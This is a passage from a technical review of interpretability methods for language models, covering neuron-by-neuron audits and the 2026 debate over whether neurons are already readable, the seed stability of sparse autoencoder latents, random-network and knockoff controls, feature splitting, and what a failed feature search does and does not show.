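The weekday circle at the end of Llama's calculation is a good place to look for the missing example of a subspace spread over many neurons. It appears some layers after the sum, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts the sum into the circle. Researchers could apply their alignment measure to the circle's plane in every MLP from layer 19 to layer 25, where a random neuron would score about 0.02. If a handful of neurons scored far higher and removing them destroyed the circle, it would be neuron-sparse like the sum. If removing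 whole MLPs destroyed the circle but removing any small group of neurons did not, it would be the missing example. If the circle survived without those MLPs, attention would be the likely source.

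## Evidence from reading neurons and latents one at a time

Steering and circuit tests both depend on labels, because a steering judge scores the text against a feature's label, and a circuit explains something only if people can tell what its nodes stand for. Researchers check these labels by auditing units one at a time. The audits of 2023 persuaded much of the field that neurons were unreadable, but a series of new audits in late 2026 reopened the question.

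### How an audit works

The auditor first runs the model over a large body of text and keeps the passages where the unit's value is highest. A person or a language model then reads them and writes a description. Finally, the auditor tests the description on new text. In a detection test, a judge who has only the description guesses which passages activate the unit. In a simulation test, the judge predicts the unit's value at every token, and the auditor compares the predictions with the real values.

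A neuron can have a second meaning that doesn't appear in its top passages. Suppose a neuron averages 10 on text about cooking and 6 on text about tax law, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the topics are equally common, the top 20 of 2,000 such passages will almost certainly all be about cooking. The description "cooking" would also pass a detection test against random passages, because few of them concern tax law. A simulation test on ordinary text is more likely to expose the error.

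Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and report two meanings for a neuron that has one, because they miss what two kinds of passage have in common.

SAE latents are easier to audit than neurons because their thresholds keep them at exactly zero on most tokens. A neuron is nonzero on nearly every token, so the auditor has to decide how much of its weak activity to explain. An SAE moves much of the corresponding activity into its reconstruction error, which auditors don't expect the latent's description to cover.

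### The audits of 2023

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* instead started from a property and looked for neurons that detect it. It limited a probe to one neuron to measure how well that neuron alone could detect the property. Some properties of the context seemed to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers, while early layers tended to represent properties with small combinations of neurons.

OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored the results with a simulation test. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 1.7%.

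Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, compared neurons with SAE latents in a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. The latents came from an SAE with more than 4,000 latents, trained on the neurons' activations. A rater scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which were which. Latents did much better, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This comparison used real neurons, whereas the early circuit studies used the arbitrary coordinates of a layer's output. But a model with 512 neurons is an extreme case, because each neuron has to serve a very large part of the language.

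Human judgements of image models support the same conclusion. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used psychophysics, the measurement of human perception, to compare neurons with features from dictionary learning. People found the dictionary features easier to understand, especially in deep layers. They count both SAEs and nonnegative matrix factorisation as dictionary learning, so the study compares single neurons with learned combinations and does not show which of the two families of methods discussed here is better.

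The size of the effect may not carry over to language models. People can see at a glance what several image patches have in common, but they have to read and compare passages of text to find out what activates a language model's neuron. There is still reason to test people, because a language model that both writes and scores descriptions may miss the same things both times.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

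In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field, himself included, had misread its early evidence. He had helped write the 2020 essay that made polysemantic neurons well known, and had started OpenAI's 2023 audit.

His best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Anyone can find some similarity between two groups of pictures after the fact, but a pool table is neither a cat nor a car, so the response to it favours the new description.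 Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

He calls the wider pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily conclude that it responds to unrelated things.

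Under superposition, concepts could share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together, so one of the neuron's meanings would give no clue to the others. Under recursive generalisation, a neuron's meanings are closely related, and a researcher who knows one has a good idea of where to look for the rest.

Cammarata supports this with new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable. He made architectural improvements of the kind developed since then to help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts rather than more unrelated ones, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several specific ones. This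 counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, because the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most.

This is good evidence about image classifiers, and it may also explain part of the human preference for dictionary features in deep layers. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store many facts that share no broader category. A network cannot merge two people's birthdays the way it can merge two kinds of car into "car".

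### Poles and percentages

For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value. A gated neuron adds its output vector v to the residual stream when its value is positive, and −v when its value is negative. Different text can activate each pole, so an auditor has to read the two separately.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, although many of these also respond to a few closely related things. He estimates that 7% have two related jobs and that nobody can yet explain 2% to 4%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his estimate for GPT-2 XL as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. GPT-2 XL has no gating and its neurons' activations never fall far below zero, so each neuron has only one pole worth reading.

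Counting poles makes neurons look more single-purpose than counting whole neurons does. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron lack one. Even a neuron with a clear job on each pole has two jobs, which may be unrelated.

SNMF can express each pole as a factor with a single weight of +1 or −1. A dictionary of all such factors rebuilds any activations perfectly, but we dismissed it earlier as a list of the neurons. If Cammarata is right, about 90% of the entries in that list have a clear meaning in Qwen3-32B. SNMF and SAEs would then need to improve on a readable dictionary that the model already contains.

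### What counts as one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also reports his view that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

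The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" illustrates the disagreement. Its history makes the grouping understandable, but a later layer cannot determine from this neuron alone whether the text is about home repairs. The neuron meets Cammarata's standard because the grouping is not arbitrary, but it is polysemantic under a standard that requires one value to mean one thing.

Some apparent mixtures do disappear on a closer look. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes the case of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on Base64 strings (text encoded as letters and digits) and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to respond to unrelated things, but it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata's tool had missed this because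 it analysed only the preceding text.

The risk in this method is that a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two groups of passages, and has to look for one only when the first description fails. One control would be to mix the top passages of two unrelated neurons and count how often the same auditor reports one main job. Without that count, it is hard to know how much of the 90% reflects the neurons and how much reflects the auditor's ingenuity.

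The comparison with 2023 is also misleading because, as thezvi points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not like for like. The model and the measure changed, and the tools improved. With the model held fixed at GPT-2 XL, the estimate rose from 1.7% to 70%. Sampling error in 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of this rise comes from better tools and a different standard.

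The standard alone could account for many of the failures, because a neuron with one main job can still fail a test that requires a description to capture half of its variance. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 on the one token in 1,000 that fits its main job, plus random background activity with a standard deviation of 1 on all tokens. A description that predicts the main job perfectly captures only 9% of the variance.

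Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activity and on choices such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. He included a number mainly because early readers wanted one, and thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more. When he considered only strong activations in small samples he had studied closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

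Other critics accept the readings but question their value. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it fires with another neuron. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two more sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

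An audit is also limited by the text it covers. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. An audit on ordinary text can only describe what a neuron does on ordinary text. If the neuron had a second function that appeared in one passage in a billion, the audit's score would not change, although that function might be the most important thing about the neuron for safety.

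### Goodfire's measurements

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of these objections. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model divides its MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron values to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2, the model gave the correct token about 6% less probability on average. So for the model as a whole, describing only the strong activations misses relatively little.

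To answer the charge of a loose standard, Tigges and colleagues judged passages by how the model processes them, not by whether they look similar. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then clustered these small circuits into modes. Passages about apparently different things belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

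AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The judge also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model recovered 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron.
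- Using the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result has the same weakness as the SNMF test, since random passages are easy negatives. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 95% of activating passages and 95% of others, and the neuron fires strongly in 3% of all passages. Then only 37% of the passages the judge picks out would activate the neuron. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The third test shows that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not that the description is complete.

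Since all the sparsity figures came from one model, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that part of the work on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Within every family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

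| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest model still needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers to predict a single token, whereas about 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama. Both figures can be right, because predicting a token involves many behaviours and agreement is only one of them.

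The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of neurons kept excludes an expert that runs on every token, which the Goodfire team had not touched. Including it raises the share to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had grouped similar tokens together before they reached the neurons. The group has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It has also not tested the claim about 90% of poles, which requires studying labels rather than sparsity.

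Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe them as widespread, and they developed a system of several AI agents because descriptions written in a single pass do not easily capture more than one concept. Goodfire's researchers would agree that single-pass descriptions have this limit, but they disagree about how many neurons would still look polysemantic after a better search.

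### Reading what a neuron writes

The audits above mostly interpret a neuron through the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B adds the same name, "John", when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the text that activates it, this neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automated description based on that text did not mention "John".

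In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron always writes the same vector, apart from its size and sign, but several kinds of text can trigger it. Shone and Dunlap do not count that as a mixture if the contribution makes sense each time.

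Their results on facts bear more directly on what neurons can express. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These facts therefore had no neuron of their own, although people could interpret the parts the model combined to produce them.

In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to steer models and detect harmful text. They selected the neurons using their top passages, descriptions and outputs, without labelled training examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. This result provides a comparison that the SNMF steering tests lacked, and it suggests that single neurons may be able to match some of the success of neuron groups.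 The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine many weak signals, and perhaps no single neuron fully covers the concept of harmfulness.

### Reading weights instead of text

Any description based on passages depends on which passages the auditor used. ROTATE, a method from April 2026, avoids this dependence by splitting a single neuron's weights into several readable directions without using any data. It could reveal a meaning that never appears in the top passages because it is rare or produces only moderate values. It also treats these directions, rather than the neuron, as the smallest unit.

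*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses a related method to study neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and it needs very little text. Some attention heads average over the surrounding words in much the same way whatever those words are. In these heads, only the denominator that normalises the attention weights depends on the whole passage, and it stays close to a typical value, which the researchers estimated from a sample text. With this value fixed, the heads' combined effect on a neuron is a simple sum over the surrounding words, and the weights in the sum show which words raise or lower the neuron's activation. One neuron they found this way distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Someone reading short passages that strongly activate such a neuron could easily miss what it does, because the evidence is scattered over many ordinary words. The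 approximation suits only heads with this stable behaviour.

### When readable neurons are not enough

One early argument for learned directions was that neurons are unreadable, so researchers need different units to start from. The new audits weaken that argument, at least for large recent models and strong activations. They also make SNMF's factors easier to check, because a person can compare a factor's label with the meanings of its neurons. For example, a factor labelled "Monday" would be suspect if its largest weights were on neurons for chemistry.

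However, even if every neuron had a clear meaning, some concepts might not have a neuron of their own. The neurons that add numbers in Llama are fairly easy to describe individually, but the sum appears only in their joint pattern. Cammarata expects something similar for "deception". He thinks of it as a useful first frame for a set of finer building blocks, which researchers will not know until they look at the neurons involved.

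The number of neurons is another reason to look for larger units. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced the release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, together with 1.3 million explanations by its users. Even if every neuron had a correct explanation, following one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would mean reading 286,000 explanations. Typical SAEs use 32 to 150 latents per token at each site, with some reconstruction error. To understand a concept that involves hundreds of readable neurons, a researcher still has to find which of them act together and in what proportions. SNMF, SAEs and DAS each offer a way to look for those combinations.

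## Evidence from repeated runs and null models: which discovered features belong to the model

A feature can have a clear label and still reflect the method's settings or training text rather than anything the model computes. SAEs and SNMF both start from random values. Researchers also choose an SAE's width, sparsity and training text, and, for SNMF, the number of factors, k, and the share of neurons that each factor keeps, p. The model's weights fix the individual neurons, but not how a method groups them. Researchers can check a feature by repeating the run to see whether it reappears. They can also apply the method to a null model, such as a network that has learned nothing, where a good method should find little.

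### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so they paired latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights both matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

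When SAEs were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being missing from another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents therefore recur reliably and others hardly ever do. Latents that recurred had better labels on average, but some that didn't were also easy to interpret, so a single run can miss an interpretable feature that another run finds. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

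Earlier studies found more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite it as one of two studies in which GPT-2 SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK, and both differences affect how many latents the runs share. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. In the table, a latent is stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a decoder column with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% do.

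| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

In the main experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs, the average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This is not directly comparable with the 42% in Pythia, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match and used dictionaries twice as wide, and they found that wider dictionaries overlap less. With longer training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

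ReLU SAEs are the most stable in the table, but they explain the least variance. Stability does not prove that the directions are correct, because a method could find the same wrong directions in every run.

### What the unstable latents are

Unstable latents seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Labels for unstable latents also contained the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (38.9% versus 11.3%) and the word "phrase" less often (4.1% versus 32.0%).

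Taken together, the unstable latents from one run span nearly the same subspace as those from another, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions spread across the whole space and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

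This fits what happens with concepts that occupy a plane, where many sets of latents can represent the same thing. For such a concept, a researcher should check whether the plane recurs rather than whether each latent does. However, the subspace in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's, so knowing that it recurs does not narrow the search much. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that the artificial data show one way instability can arise, but do not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

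Repeated runs can also improve a dictionary. In one study, researchers pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

### Whether SNMF finds the same groups twice

Shafran and colleagues describe SNMF as robust to its starting values. They compared starting from random numbers, k-means and singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions. In layer 23 of Llama, the average steering scores were 0.45, 0.47 and 0.41 respectively, and these differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.3 between factors. The largest gap was for detection in layer 25, where random numbers scored 1.89, k-means 1.58 and singular value decomposition 2.07, but the spread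 between factors was about 1.7. Sparser factors steered slightly better, and using more factors usually improved detection.

These are all average scores, and two runs can score the same even if they found different factors. Shafran and colleagues did not match the factors of one run with those of another, so it is untested whether SNMF finds the same neuron groups when the seed or the dataset changes. It may not, because several factorisations can fit the same activations equally well.

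Two random groups of 143 neurons in a Llama layer share 1.4 neurons on average, so if factors from separate runs shared 70, chance could not explain it. Changing the training sentences would be a harder test than changing the seed. The factor for forms of "resonate" might have arisen only because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote those sentences, used the word often, and SNMF might never produce it from ordinary text.

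### Neurons that recur across models

Neurons stay the same between runs of an interpretability method but change if the model is retrained. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call a pair Rosetta Neurons if each is the other's closest match by correlation.

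Across language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match is a third to a half as large. The matches are not an artifact of the procedure, since untrained networks gave very few and shuffling the token positions of one trained model left only 20 to 100.

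Matching neurons also tended to be more selective. One in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from code in other languages with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share to superposition. In their account, a model's most important features have nearly dedicated neurons, while the rest are mixed in ways that differ between models. The account assumes that features outnumber neurons, so its good fit is not independent evidence for superposition. Their measure of selectivity in language models depends on whether a neuron's output vector promotes a small set of tokens, so a neuron with a clear role in grammar or formatting could score low.

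Finding matching neurons in different models is strong evidence that training on language tends to produce them. The lack of a match is weak evidence to the contrary, because two neurons in one model may do the same work as one neuron in another. A neuron found in only one model is still part of how that model works.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a label for each sampled latent, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in new passages were the ones that activate the latent. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained model. The gap was wider in the smallest models and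 narrow at 6.9 billion parameters.

The result makes sense because a random network still gives each token its own vector. The word "Monday" produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and "the word Monday" will be an accurate label for that latent. When Heap and colleagues gave tokens a new random vector at each appearance, the scores fell to near chance.

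The latents did differ between trained and random models. In trained models, they became less tied to single tokens in later layers, whereas in random models they stayed specific to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models.

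Repeated runs distinguish a trained model from a random one more clearly than detection scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high detection scores. Shafran and colleagues report no such control for SNMF. They instruct the labeller to prefer the simplest connection between tokens, so SNMF could probably also find readable factors in a random network.

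### Random directions in place of learned ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but made part of the SAE random. One baseline has a decoder of fixed random directions, and another has a fixed random encoder. In a third, each decoder column can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

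| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. A decoder column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even when the decoder is completely fixed, the encoder can learn which tokens should activate each latent, and label tests measure only those activations. The comparison shows that these scores cannot validate an SAE's directions, but it does not show that the directions of trained SAEs are random.

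Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. According to a rough formula from sparse coding theory, this requires 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 100, dimensions, so the data had just enough. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features with a cosine above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

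When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK may not carry over to language models, since the two had almost the same stability and variance explained on GPT-2. The bias towards common features is more likely to, because rare features contribute little to the reconstruction loss.

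### Knockoffs

A researcher who compares thousands of latents with one property of the text will find some that correlate with it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, which are fake copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with each other as the originals, but carry no extra information about the property. A classifier receives both sets, and each latent gets the score

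W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method picks the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

so that on average at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries.

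Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 movie-review sentences with positive or negative labels, using the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M. It selected 129 latents, of which about 13 may be false. He concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not support this because it measures only whether a latent helps predict a review's sentiment. A latent that perfectly detected "Monday" would fail. The test also limits only false discoveries, so it can miss latents that do carry sentiment.

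The 10% guarantee depends on the knockoff copies following the same distribution as the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but one of the selected latents is zero on about 95% of inputs. Knockoffs are still useful for the narrower claim that a set of latents or SNMF factors is associated with a particular property.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. In feature splitting, a small SAE may have one latent for days of the week where a larger one has seven, one for each day. In absorption, a general latent stays off where a specific one applies. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a latent for words that start with "L" can be inactive on "lion" because that word has its own latent. Someone who looked only at the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model does not register the first letter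 of "lion". The sparsity penalty encourages absorption, as in the example of "Paris" and "city", because one latent that combines two features is penalised less than two separate ones.

Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how the model composes concepts from neurons, and is not necessarily a by-product of SAE training. Their seven weekday factors share a core of neurons, which is good evidence that the model reuses neurons. Their wider test of broad and narrow factors is weaker evidence. The narrow factors under one broad factor promoted almost entirely different tokens, but their overlap with the broad factor follows partly from the algebra, as noted earlier.

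Reuse of neurons cannot fully explain feature splitting. An SAE also lowers its loss by covering a plain circle with more and more latents, even when the data contain no hierarchy. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which JumpReLU and TopK SAEs split features more often than ReLU SAEs. How a model composes its concepts does not depend on the type of SAE, so it cannot explain that difference. The L1 penalty alone cannot explain it either, since TopK SAEs have none, but any limit on active latents can favour narrow ones.

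A small example shows how the two explanations can both hold. Suppose each weekday's activation is the sum of a part common to all days and a part of its own, both of length 1 and at right angles. Eight latents, one for the common part and seven for the days, would match this structure and have an L1 penalty of 2 per token. Seven latents that each combine the common part with one day's own part have a penalty of only 1.41, so the SAE would not represent the common part separately, even though the model uses it. SNMF has no such penalty, but seven combined factors also reconstruct the data exactly. Similarly, Shafran and colleagues found the shared core only when they compared the neurons of the seven day factors.

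The model's composition can explain why there are narrower features to find, while the method's settings determine how it divides them. Running SNMF on a randomly initialised network would help separate these effects. The names of the days have unrelated vectors in such a network, so their factors should not share a core of neurons, and any shared core would come from the method.

### Latents that never activate

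A latent is dead if it is inactive on every token. ReLU passes no gradient to an inactive latent, so the reconstruction loss cannot revive it. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that many latents died when they trained SAEs on MLP layers. Dead latents make a dictionary smaller than its stated width. If 70% of 28,672 latents on Llama's MLP activations were dead, the remaining 8,602 would be fewer than the layer's 14,336 neurons, and the dictionary would no longer be overcomplete.

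Later training methods add a second loss for dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues take theirs from Gao and colleagues, and count a latent as dead after more than 20 batches without activating. The dead latents that respond most strongly to the current batch are then trained to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, so they receive a gradient again. This keeps more of the dictionary in use, but it doesn't guarantee that a revived latent represents a concept.

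The problem can return when there is too little training data, as in the 100-latent SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on 200 sentences. Early failures on MLP layers are therefore poor evidence that concepts there are inseparable, and we can infer little about larger SAEs from the poor results of very small ones.

### What a failed search shows

If a search finds no feature for a concept, the conclusion depends on the method:

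| Search | What finding nothing supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of single neurons | No neuron clearly stands for the concept in the text examined | A group of neurons carries it |
| SNMF on one layer | None of the k factors fits the concept in this text | It needs more neurons or factors, is rare in the text, or lies in another layer or an attention block |
| SAE | This dictionary has no clear latent for it | Another seed or width finds it, several latents divide it up, or it is in the reconstruction error |
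| DAS | No subspace of the tested size controls the chosen variable at this site | The variable acts elsewhere or nonlinearly, or the training of DAS failed |

None of these results alone shows that the model lacks the concept. Before claiming that it does, a researcher should check whether the text contains enough examples. A concept that appears on one token in 100,000 occurs about 5,000 times in the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used, but would probably not occur at all in the 4,000 tokens used for SNMF. The next step is to vary the seed, width and layer. If a latent appears in 5% of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it, so pooling a few runs is not enough to rule out such a latent.

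Running a supervised method on the same activations is a more efficient check. If a probe or DAS finds a concept that SNMF and the SAE did not, the activations contain the information and the unsupervised methods failed to recover it. If the supervised method also fails, the researcher can add an artificial concept of known strength to the activations and test whether each method recovers it. If a method can't recover the artificial concept, its results give no evidence about the real one.

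To claim that a concept is present in a model, a researcher should show that the feature, or the subspace it belongs to, recurs across seeds and across separate samples of text. The feature's label should hold up on new passages that include near misses, and the same procedure should give clearly worse results on a randomised model. To claim that the model uses the concept, the researcher also has to intervene. For an SNMF factor, that means changing the values of its neurons and comparing the effect with that of changing random neuron groups of the same size and strength. Steering with the factor's direction cannot replace this test, as explained earlier.
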